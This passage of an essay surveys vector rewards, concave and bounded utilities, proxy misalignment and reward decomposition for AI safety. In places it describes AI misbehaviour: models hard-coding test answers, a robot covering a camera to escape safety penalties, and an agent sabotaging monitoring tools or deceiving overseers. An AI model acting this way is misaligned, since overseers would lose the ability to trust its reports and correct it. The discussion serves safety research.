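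Similarly, training on a vector reward with a smooth non-linear function under SER amounts to training on a scalar reward whose weights change as the averages change. Suppose the agent should maximise average task reward multiplied by average safety reward, and the current averages are 10 and 1. A small gain in average task reward then raises the product by 1 per unit, and a small gain in average safety reward raises it by 10 per unit, so the next update is the same as for a scalar reward with weights of 1 on task and 10 on safety. If the averages later become 5 and 4, the weights change to 4 and 5.

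One of several replies to Turner concerns scope. In 2023 he added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without using a model of the environment to plan. An agent that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward does choose on the basis of reward. The agents in the gridworlds are closer to this kind, since they estimate future rewards and compare the estimates to pick an action. Some critics go further, saying that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that reward is the target for both people and language models.

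Others point to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. Language models sometimes write the expected answers to a test directly into their code instead of solving the problem, which looks like pursuing reward. Turner replies that these models have found an unintended solution to the task. A model that pursued reward for its own sake would instead, for example, search for whatever input gets the highest score from its reward model. The behaviour can be harmful either way, but the distinction affects what the model is likely to do if it can tamper with the reward directly.

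A more moderate reply distinguishes what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy aims to do. The algorithm favours policies that get high rewards, even if the resulting policy never considers reward. Designers therefore still have good reason to care about the reward, because it determines which habits training strengthens. But they can't infer the agent's aims from the reward function, whether it is a vector or a scalar, so they also have to test what the robot does when someone crouches behind a trolley.

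## Concave and bounded utilities as a limit on extreme outcomes

An agent that maximises a weighted sum, like the pebble agent, will accept any loss on one objective for a large enough gain on another. Some supporters of vector rewards want to block such trades with a concave utility on each objective, so that each further unit of gain adds less and each further unit of loss takes away more. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) designed several such functions in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* and tested them on small simulated tasks.

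### The exponential-log function

Their preferred function has the name split-function exp-log loss aversion. It uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

f(x) = ln(1 + x) when x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) when x is 0 or below

The agent applies f to each objective, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest sum. Suppose a warehouse robot can follow plan P, which scores 100 on task and −3 on safety, or plan Q, which scores 10 on task and 0 on safety. Under a plain sum, P wins by 97 to 10. The function reverses this:

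- P: ln(101) + 1 − e³ ≈ 4.6 − 19.1 = −14.5
- Q: ln(11) + 0 ≈ 2.4

The next table gives the task total above which a plan that harms safety would beat Q.

| Loss on safety | Plain sum | Exponential-log function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 11 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | about 6,500 |
| 3 | 13 | about 2.1 billion |

A fairly small gain can still offset a loss of 0.3, but offsetting a loss of 3 would take a larger gain than a warehouse robot could deliver. Some finite gain is always enough, though, because a logarithm has no upper limit.

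A bounded utility can ensure that no gain makes up for certain losses. Smith and colleagues also tried using 1 − e^(−x), which never rises above 1, for both gains and losses. Compared with doing nothing, a safety loss of more than about 0.69 then lowers utility by more than 1, so no gain on the task objective can make up for it. However, the ceiling applies to each objective separately. Ten other objectives near their ceilings add up to almost 10, enough to outweigh a safety loss of up to about 2.4.

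Smith and colleagues call this approach soft maximin because a sum of concave utilities gives the most weight to the lowest objective but, unlike the max-min rule, still counts the others. In the running example, the exponential-log function scores B = (4, 4) at 3.2 and both A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) at 2.4, so the agent chooses B.

To give this protection, a utility function must flatten large gains as well as magnify large losses. Another of the paper's functions squares safety losses but leaves the task reward unchanged. P then scores 100 − 9 = 91 and Q scores 10, so the robot chooses P again.

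### Units and zero points

The result for P and Q also depends on the units designers use to record harm. If the units are ten times larger, P becomes (100, −0.3). Its score is now 4.6 − 0.35, or about 4.3, and Q's is 2.4, so the robot chooses P even though nothing in the warehouse has changed.

Weighted sums also depend on units, but less so. The change of units shrinks a linear penalty by a factor of 10 and the exponential penalty by a factor of about 55, from 19.1 to 0.35.

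Units that are too small cause the opposite problem. If a scrape that should count as −0.5 is recorded as −5, the concave function turns it into a penalty of 147, which no realistic task total can offset. The robot may then refuse to move. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when the concave function rules out a plan that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. In the original example, the robot wouldn't need to ask, because Q is available.

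Designers also have to decide what counts as zero, because the function treats gains and losses differently. Suppose the robot starts each day with 10 safety points and loses 3 under P. The plans become P = (100, 7) and Q = (10, 10), with scores of 6.7 and 4.8, so P again scores higher. For an objective such as low impact, Smith and colleagues mention the default course of the world as a possible zero point, but they list the choice as an open question.

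According to the 2022 paper, its function suits values mostly between −3 and 3, although values in the test tasks often fall far outside that range. The paper proposes multiplying each objective by a constant so that its average distance from zero is 1, but leaves this for future work. The constant would depend on the agent's experience, so a robot that had caused only trivial scrapes would scale them up to an average of 1 and might then be too timid to work.

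### Tests on small tasks

Smith and colleagues tested the function on the four low-impact gridworlds, in the same rerun that compared the thresholded agent with a weighted sum. The average hidden scores of the exponential-log agent and the thresholded agent were:

| Task | Exponential-log, during training | Thresholded, during training | Exponential-log, after training | Thresholded, after training |
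|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

The exponential-log agent did better during training on three of the four tasks, most clearly on Breakable Bottles. In some repetitions of that task, the thresholded agent's task score stopped improving at about episode 2,000 and caught up only at about episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues think this happened because the thresholded agent mostly ignores the task until it has secured its impact reward, while the exponential-log agent always gives some weight to both task and impact.

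They tested this explanation by rounding the agent's estimates before applying the function, so that the agent could not detect small changes. Rounding the impact estimates to the nearest whole number lowered the training score on Breakable Bottles from about 6.6 to 4.1. Rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4, slightly below the thresholded agent's score.

In Sokoban, the thresholded agent did much better than the agent using the new function. The paper's abstract says the new function achieved the same optimal performance after learning, but this is true of only three tasks. The safe solution in Sokoban scores 40, and pushing the box into the corner scores −4. The new function's average of 4.36 is exactly what 100 trained agents would get if 19 found the safe solution and 81 pushed the box into the corner. For an agent meant to avoid irreversible damage, such poor performance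 after training is a more serious weakness than slow learning.

The Sokoban result also changed between versions of the work. An earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, reported a training average of 11.06 for the exponential-log agent and 10.91 for the thresholded one. The exponential-log agent's fall from 11.06 to −10.29 in the later version suggests that the result depends heavily on details of the set-up.

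Calibration is one such detail. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by 10, the exponential-log agent scored the full 40 on Sokoban after training. When they divided it by 10, which is the change of units in the example of P and Q, the agent's score on Breakable Bottles fell from 36.00 to 16.02. The thresholded agent's score fell only to 27.58, and an agent that simply added the rewards scored 27.51, so with badly chosen units the concave function was worse than no transformation. The comparison is a little unfair to the concave function, because nobody had tuned it for these tasks, while the thresholded agent's designers had tuned its threshold.

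Rescaling the task reward did less damage. The exponential-log agent kept its best scores on Breakable Bottles and Doors whether the task reward was 100 times smaller or 100 times larger, because the logarithm flattens large gains. Its designers wanted this protection, but the agent's score on Unbreakable Bottles still fell to 33.23 at the largest scale.

The two approaches might work better together. In the discussion of their earlier post, Smith and colleagues suggest giving safety objectives as a group strict priority over performance objectives and using a concave sum within each group.

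Another experiment shows a drawback of putting a ceiling on utility. An agent moves between tiles that supply food, drink or gold. Food and drink run down over time, but gold doesn't. Smith and colleagues compared their function with a bounded one that Rolf proposed in 2020, which ranks options the same way as 1 − e^(−x). Both agents kept food and drink in balance. In a simpler version without gold, an agent that used a plain sum settled on a single resource.

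When the gold tile paid 16 times as much as the food tile, the exponential-log agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and accepted slightly less food and drink. The bounded agent spent only 40 steps there, because its visits peaked at a much lower gold value and fell as the value rose further. Smith and colleagues count this as a weakness, because people want useful agents to take large gains. But if the high gold value had come from a faulty sensor, the bounded agent would have been much harder to draw away from food and drink.

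### Transforming step rewards or learned values

In all these experiments, the agent applied the function to its learned values, which are estimates of the average reward still to come on each objective. Transforming each step's reward or each run's total can give very different scores, as four cases without discounting show:

| Case | Each step's reward | Learned average | Each run's total |
|---|---|---|---|
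| Safety falls by 0.1 on each of 30 steps | −3.2 | −19.1 | −19.1 |
| Safety rises by 3, then falls by 3 | −17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety has a 1% chance of falling by 10 at once | −220 | −0.1 | −220 |
| Task rises by 1 on each of 100 steps | 69.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The second row supports Smith and colleagues' expectation that transforming step rewards makes an agent more cautious. In the first row, the transformation makes the agent little more cautious about harm that builds up slowly, because 30 small losses are penalized only slightly more than they would be under a plain sum.

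Gains that build up slowly cause a similar problem. Suppose P earns its 100 task points one step at a time and does all its harm in a single step. When the function is applied to each step's reward, P scores 69.3 − 19.1 = 50.2, while Q scores 6.9 for its ten points, so the robot chooses P, even in the original units. The function limits how much the robot can gain from any one step, but the total gain from many ordinary steps can still outweigh serious harm.

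Applying an exponential penalty to learned values has a different weakness. Averaging happens before the penalty, so a 1% chance of losing 10 is treated as a certain loss of 0.1 and is barely penalized. This is the difference between SER and ESR, and here it makes the penalty for a rare disaster about 2,000 times smaller. A designer who chose the penalty to prevent disasters would probably not expect this.

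Learned values also cover only future rewards. If the robot has already lost 3 units of safety, losing another should raise the penalty by 34.5, from 19.1 to 53.6. An agent that ignores past losses counts the new one as only 1.7. To deal with this, Smith and colleagues gave their agents a memory of past rewards in the food and gold tasks. They left it out of the gridworlds because it hadn't improved performance there.

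### The same protection with a scalar reward

A scalar reward can give an agent the same protection if, as in *AETDICE*, it equals the change in the transformed totals after each step. When the safety total falls from 0 to −1, the agent loses 1.7. When it falls from −2 to −3, the agent loses 12.7. Over the whole run, the rewards add up to −14.5 for P and 2.4 for Q, so a scalar maximiser chooses Q for the same reason as a vector-reward agent that transforms its totals.

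This again requires including the running totals in the state, because a Markov reward alone cannot express the logarithm or exponential of a return, by Skalse and Abate's second theorem. An ordinary Markov reward is enough if the designer transforms each step's reward instead.

The benefit therefore comes from the shape of the function. Task and safety still need separate measurements, because a combined total of 97 could come from (100, −3), which scores −14.5, or from (97, 0), which scores 4.6. But a program outside the agent can take those measurements and give the agent a single number.

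Transforming learned averages is harder to reproduce with a scalar reward, for the same reason that SER is. But this version gives negligible weight to a 1% chance of disaster, so the difficulty of reproducing it is no reason to think it safe.

### Ceilings and small probabilities

A bounded utility limits how much an agent can gain, but the agent may still take extreme measures to secure the last part of that gain. Nick Bostrom made this point with variants of the paperclip maximiser. Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 if it makes at least a million paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. Once it has made them, more paperclips add no utility, but it can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it could recount them, build better sensors and take over more computers to check the sensors.

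If those steps raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, its expected utility rises by 0.0009. A maximiser will take the steps even for this tiny gain if nothing in its utility function counts against them.

A small loss on a second objective can be enough to stop the agent. Suppose its utility also includes safety, with the exponential-log function, and taking over the computers lowers safety by 0.01. Its utility then falls by about 0.01, more than ten times what it stands to gain. An agent that is already 99.9% sure of success can gain at most 0.001, so it won't knowingly accept a larger loss on any objective it counts. Bostrom's problem therefore remains mainly for harms the agent doesn't count or that its designers have recorded in units that are too large.

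The exponential penalty creates a similar pressure in the other direction. If an agent transforms the total of each run, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 units of safety carries an expected penalty of about 485, while a task total of 10¹⁰⁰ is worth only about 230. The agent would therefore give up any conceivable amount of work to remove that small risk. It might also take drastic steps, such as locking everyone out of the warehouse, if its safety measure didn't penalise them.

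Designers can't avoid this by putting a floor under the utility while keeping it concave. If a concave function rises anywhere, it must fall without limit as losses grow, unless the losses have a limit. A floor is also dangerous, because an agent already near it has little reason to avoid doing more harm.

### Objectives that designers leave out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent's objective omits something people care about. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people are better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. Each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives a robot a proxy, a substitute objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

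Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

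For example, suppose that the minimum for each attribute is 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where people's utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, it may pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where people's utility is 20. A designer who checked the system at that point would have seen only improvement. But the system keeps going until it reaches about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where people's utility is only 14.1.

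The theorem covers any proxy that is continuous and always increases with the attributes it includes, so it also applies to concave and bounded utilities. If the system maximises the sum of ln(1 + x) for revenue and engagement, it ends at the same point. With the bounded utility 1 − e^(−x) for each, moving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to the final state raises its score only from about 1.987 to 1.998, but the system still removes all diversity and well-being to get that increase. A concave utility affects how an agent divides resources between the objectives it includes, but gives the agent no reason to leave any for the objectives it omits.

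How badly people fare depends on how low the missing attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns cases where people's utility can stay above a given level only while every attribute remains within a finite range. In exactly these cases, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough. The finite-range condition fails if, for example, attributes are interchangeable one for one, both in the resources they use and in their value to people. The robot can then trade one for another forever without making people worse off.

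The model assumes that the robot optimises without limit and that the attributes compete for the same resources. Real agents may stop earlier, and some neglected attributes may not compete with the ones being optimised. Even so, the theorem is a strong reason not to rely on the shape of the utility function alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that their results support limiting an agent's impact and letting people revise its objective as it works.

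### Objectives with a set point

One way to avoid the first theorem's conclusion is to use objectives that stop rewarding more of a quantity once there is enough. Living things keep body temperature and blood sugar near a target (homeostasis), and both too much and too little are harmful. A designer can imitate this with a utility such as −(x − target)², which peaks at the target and falls on either side. This function is concave and bounded above, but unlike the earlier ones, it doesn't keep rising as x grows.

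In the recommendation example, suppose the system aims for exactly 5 on revenue and 5 on engagement quality. This uses 50 of the 100 units of resources, so diversity and well-being could also stay at 5. The system has no reason to push them below 5, or to protect them.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, links to Pihlakas's argument that set points make AI safer because a limited target lowers the stakes of each objective and reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour. Bostrom's point about certainty also applies to set points. If an agent is scored on keeping a room at 20 degrees and random events keep changing the temperature, it can raise its expected score by controlling more of their causes, such as the doors, the people who open them and the power supply. Set points remove the incentive to accumulate without end, but they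 may leave an incentive to seek control.

### Runaway behaviour in language models

Language models offer a test of whether agents respect such limits when told about them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple tasks in text form. Each model attempted each task ten times, and each attempt lasted 100 steps. After every step, the model saw the current levels and its rewards. The tasks were:

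- harvesting a resource that grows back, without depleting it
- keeping one level near a target despite random changes
- keeping two independent levels near their targets
- dividing a limited harvest between two goods, each with diminishing returns

Both models largely succeeded with a single target but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second level 287 units above its target by step 28. Starting at step 31, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and the additions kept growing with few interruptions until they reached 325 units at step 99. By then the second level was 10,984 units above its target, while the first was within 6 units of its own. In another run, the model kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overshoot and ended with one level 227 units too high.

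The models made a similar mistake when dividing the harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first good at nearly every step. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If each good had a logarithmic utility, another unit of the second would then have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, but GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one good from step 6 in one run with the hint.

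Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models look bounded and multi-objective but still seem biased towards maximising a single objective without limit. However, the models lost reward when they overshot the target, so a true maximiser of those rewards would have stopped there. The failures therefore show that an agent may not follow even well-designed incentives, not that concave or set-point utilities give the wrong incentives.

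Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have combined objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a weighted sum, under which pursuing just one is often good enough. They also suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own recent answers. This second explanation fits the run with 15, 20 and 25 units especially well, because those answers look like a continued number sequence. It would also explain why GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 units in one run of the resource task, for no apparent benefit.

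One way to test these explanations is to show the models only the current levels and none of their earlier answers. The runaway behaviour should become rarer if the models are copying themselves, and should continue if training has given them a lasting preference for maximisation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose haven't separated the two explanations. Their paper also gives selected excerpts from failed runs instead of overall failure rates, and some runs succeeded to the end. Newer and larger models may behave differently.

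## What a visible reward vector reveals

Steven Byrnes has proposed an agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary scalar maximiser but receives a vector reward. He thinks the vector makes the agent safer because people can inspect it. Reducing the vector to a scalar can't refute this claim, since two agents that behave identically can differ in how much a person learns by looking inside them.

He makes the proposal in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), a blog post he presents as brainstorming by someone still learning the field.

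### What a single value leaves out

Byrnes expects an AGI to have a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a thought, action or plan. The AGI would favour the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose engineers find that an AGI is thinking about its own thought processes. It may be planning a harmless improvement or planning to sabotage the tools the engineers use to monitor it. In either case, the value function shows only that the thought has a high value.

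A single value also doesn't distinguish what an agent is rewarded for from what merely helps it get rewards. If a warehouse robot assigns a high value to going to its charger, engineers can't tell from the number whether it is rewarded for charging or needs the power to deliver parcels.

Byrnes assumes that designers will build the reward from many meaningful parts anyway. An AGI might first get rewards for predicting speech sounds correctly, and later for following commands. Engineers might even want to know whether the AGI favours a plan because of yesterday's command or last week's.

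### Learning a value for each reward

Designers usually add up the parts before the agent receives them. Byrnes would give the agent each part separately and have it learn a value for each one by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate after every step. For each component c, the update is:

V_c(s) ← V_c(s) + α × [r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, r_c is the reward for that component, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose α is 0.5 and there is no discounting:

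| | Task | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward on this step | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Estimate for the new state | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Prediction error | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| New estimate | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

A scalar learner uses only the last column, where the step went slightly worse than expected. The vector learner reaches the same total, but a person can also see that the task went better than expected and safety went much worse.

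The agent adds up the components when it compares options, and it uses the total prediction error to train its policy, the part that suggests options. Byrnes therefore says that the change makes no difference to the system's inputs and outputs. This is exactly true if the agent stores its estimates in a table. A neural network with several outputs would make somewhat different errors from a network with one, and Byrnes expects the separate outputs to help it learn.

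He estimates that the extra outputs would need only a few percent more compute, whereas separate policies would need several times as much. He leaves the policy unchanged, so engineers could see why the agent accepted an option but not why it generated that option.

With a visible reward vector, engineers can trace a value back to its source, even when the connection is indirect. For example, if the robot charges only to make deliveries, the charger's value would appear under parcels. A commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, already had extra prediction outputs, which its developers used mostly for diagnosis.

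### Explaining a choice by its trade-off

Separate values also let an agent explain what it gave up. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has destroyed a vase and whose owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot learned only a single value, it can answer only that swerving would have reduced that value by 3.451. Separate values would let it answer that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase, but would have made it 0.5% more likely to run into the family dog.

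The owner can check this answer. If the vase was certain to break and swerving would cause one extra collision with the dog in 200 cases, the robot's choice makes sense only if hitting the dog is more than 200 times as bad as breaking the vase. An owner who thinks a bump would only annoy the dog will conclude that the utility function is wrong. If the dog was asleep upstairs, the utility function may be fine and the risk estimate is wrong.

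*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives figures from a trained agent that plays the Atari game Gopher. Its reward has two components, named Gopher and Ground:

| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Move left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The agent prefers to move left without firing because it expects to gain much more on Gopher than it loses on Ground.

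Such comparisons are hard to read when there are many components. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore propose minimum sufficient explanations, which include only the fewest components needed to account for the preference. For example, if an action has advantages of 5, 2 and 1 and one disadvantage of 4, the advantage of 5 is enough because it outweighs the disadvantage.

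Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to explain what would have happened under other trade-offs. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, built a planner that does this for a delivery robot meant to keep travel time, collisions and intrusiveness low. For each objective, the planner searches for a route that does better than the chosen one and reports what would get worse. For example, it might explain that it rejected a route five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions was 0.4 higher. If no route does better on an objective, it reports that.

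### The same explanations from a scalar reward

A scalar reward can express every preference that these explanations require. The Gopher agent maximises a plain sum, and Sukkerd and colleagues' planner minimises a weighted sum of costs. A scalar agent can give the same explanations if its reward is a known sum and it keeps a separate value estimate for each term.

This technique is called reward decomposition. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy, and let w_c be the weight on component c. Then:

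Q(s, a) = Σ w_c × Q_c(s, a)

The equation holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to many actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value function together. It uses the separate estimates to help designers find out why an agent isn't learning.

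All the component values have to be estimated for the same policy. Suppose an action leads to a choice between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), the task and safety returns from the running example. If the task value is estimated for a policy that chooses A and the safety value for a policy that chooses C, each is 10. Their sum is 20, but no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

With a non-linear scalarisation function, the component values may not add up to the overall value. The even coin flip between A and C has component values of 5 and 5, but its value is 0 under ESR when the scalarisation function is the smaller total, so a person who saw only (5, 5) would greatly overestimate it.

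Under SER, with the smaller average as the scalar, the coin flip's value is 5. A person who knows the function can then use the vector to explain the choice, but can't divide the 5 between task and safety, because raising either average alone would leave the value unchanged. Smith and colleagues' exponential-log function is easier to explain. When an agent applies it to learned values, the result is still a sum of the transformed values, so a person could see that plan P scores 4.6 for task and −19.1 for safety.

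A designer can also add separate forecasts to a scalar agent with a non-linear objective. The end-of-run construction already gives the agent its running totals, so the designer could train an extra predictor for each one. But the agent would still choose by its scalar value, so a mistaken forecast wouldn't affect its behaviour and might go unnoticed. In Byrnes's design, people read the same numbers that the agent uses to compare options, which makes those numbers better evidence of its reasons.

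Mannion and colleagues are right that an agent can hardly connect its behaviour to particular reward terms once designers have merged them, but this is because the designers discard the separate signals. Transparency requires keeping those signals and learning a value for each, which an agent can do while maximising a single sum.

### Tests with people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether component values help people understand an agent. In the study, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. The agent maximised the sum of six types of reward, such as those for destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones.

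One group saw bars showing the agent's six component values for each possible action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. Before each decision, participants predicted what the agent would attack. At the end, they described how it made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

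People who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012). Eight participants noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. This error was hard to detect from behaviour alone, because the trained agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. The error arose because the agent's estimates were based on its behaviour during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random.

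The bars were less useful for predicting what the agent would do. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve with practice. On one decision that depended on the agent's own health, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. On three others, the group with both bars and maps did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both also timed out 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

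Byrnes has suggested that a vector could have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. If participants struggled with six bars per action and a set of maps, people would need software to find the few entries that matter in a vector that long.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward decomposition helped people judge an agent's preferences in a driving task and in Pac-Man. But participants had to say which reward components the agent preferred, which is close to what the bars display. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

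Sukkerd and colleagues used a harder test, closer to real oversight. They gave each participant a price per unit of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, then asked whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half the time it was not, because the robot had planned with different priorities. All 99 participants in the analysis saw the route's expected result on each objective, and about half also saw the planner's explanation of alternative routes.

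The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. The fitted statistical model implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| What the participant saw | Robot shared the priorities | Robot had other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Results on each objective | 68% | 44% |
| Results and alternative routes | 89% | 75% |

People who saw only the results were no better than chance at recognising a robot with the wrong priorities. Participants were also about as confident in those cases as in the others. Seeing the vector was therefore not enough for an overseer's most important task, which also requires knowing what else the agent could have done.

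### Reward models with several scores

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that scores the language models' answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking often arises when developers compress a complex goal into a signal that can't represent it, and recommends splitting the goal into explicit parts.

Some recent systems grade each answer on several criteria separately. The judge in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) grades answers on one rubric item at a time and asks the grader to quote or paraphrase the evidence for each grade, so people can compare the grade with the answer.

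These scores reveal less than the bars in the strategy game. The bars showed what the agent predicted when it made a choice. A reward model's scores show why an answer earned a high reward, but not why the language model wrote it, especially since the reward may not have become the model's goal.

The scores are also easy to misread. In the judge's instructions, complexity and verbosity are descriptions, not targets, so a high score on either may not mean a better answer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) scores harm from 0 to 3. Level 2 covers both noticeable damage and the death of individuals, so two answers that both score 2 could differ in whether anyone dies.

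A component may not measure the quality it is named after. *HARVE* (2026) warns that language models can earn reward through length or polished style without being more accurate, and reports severe failures of certain kinds in eight open-source scalar reward models. A score labelled "correctness" could have the same fault, and people might trust it more because of the label.

*HARVE*'s proposed repair shows that researchers can also look inside scalar reward models. Such a model calculates its score as a weighted sum of its internal features. *HARVE* compares a small number of good and hacked answers to find combinations of features associated with hacking, then removes the part of the weights that rewards them. *reward-lens* (2026) offers broader tools for tracing a score to parts of the network, and tests them on two reward models with about 695 pairs of answers each.

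Researchers can therefore still inspect a reward model that has a single output, but they have to find its components afterwards and work out what each one means. This is harder than recording separate signals from the start.

### Equal returns and different behaviour

Even accurate components can leave out something important. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* gives the example of a treasure-hunting submarine with two objectives, valuable treasure and a short trip. There is treasure on both sides of its starting point, so one policy can go left and another right with almost the same return vector. If the waters on the left belong to a hostile country and the designers forgot to include this, the vector does not reveal the danger.

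The paper proposes a way to find such cases. It records 50 runs of each policy and uses a neural network to turn them into a point, so that policies with similar behaviour lie close together. It then checks whether policies with similar returns are also neighbours in behaviour. Trustworthiness and continuity measure the match in opposite directions, and a score of 1 means that the neighbours match perfectly:

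| Environment | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Simulated robot, MO-HalfCheetah | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Simulated robot, MO-Hopper | 0.945 | 0.951 |

High overall scores can hide exceptions. Among the 160 policies for MO-Hopper, one lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour on the Pareto front stayed more upright and moved smoothly. Someone choosing between them by their returns would have had no reason to expect this difference.

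The method flags pairs of policies for people to examine, but can't determine whether a difference matters. The results for each of the two simulated robots come from a single training run, and the researchers tuned the network by hand. They didn't test whether the warnings lead people to choose better policies.

Averages can also hide differences between runs, as they do when the coin flip leaves some runs with no safety. Mannion and colleagues suggest that an agent could report the probabilities of different rewards for each objective. Those probabilities would show the coin flip, but not which way the submarine went.

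### What a capable agent could hide

Separate values wouldn't fully answer Byrnes's question about sabotage either. They show which reward an agent expects, but not how the agent plans to get that reward. Suppose a warehouse robot loses safety reward whenever a camera records a collision. A plan to cover the camera would have a high safety value, because the robot would expect no more penalties. Engineers would have to examine the plan to discover the problem. Byrnes doesn't expect his proposal to solve interpretability, and hopes only to make the value function "less than totally useless" for it.

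Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, but they still expect separate objectives to make it more transparent. How much these objectives help depends partly on where the explanation of the agent's choices comes from. If the agent writes its own report, it can claim to have made any trade-off. If engineers read the values directly from the part of the agent that compares options, the agent can't falsify them without risking a change in its own choices. Even with accurate values, the agent might still mislead the engineers by limiting the options earlier, for instance if its policy suggests only those that serve a hidden aim.

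The user studies don't test this possibility, because neither the game agent nor the delivery robot was trying to mislead anyone. They support using separate values to find ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong estimate or a badly chosen priority, but provide no evidence that people could use those values to catch a deceptive agent.

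## Trade-off weights that people can change

Steven Byrnes liked vector rewards for their transparency, and also because people can change how an agent combines the entries while it is running. In his comment on Smith and colleagues' post, he suggested that brains work partly like this. The same plan to eat gains points when a person is hungry and loses points when they feel sick. The owner of a warehouse robot might similarly want to put more weight on speed at night and more on safety when visitors arrive.

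### New scores from stored vectors

Suppose the robot has learned the task and safety returns of its three policies: A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). With weights of 0.8 on task and 0.2 on safety, the policies score 8, 4 and 2, so the robot follows A. If the owner changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the robot recalculates the scores from the same returns, gets 2, 4 and 8, and switches to C without further training.

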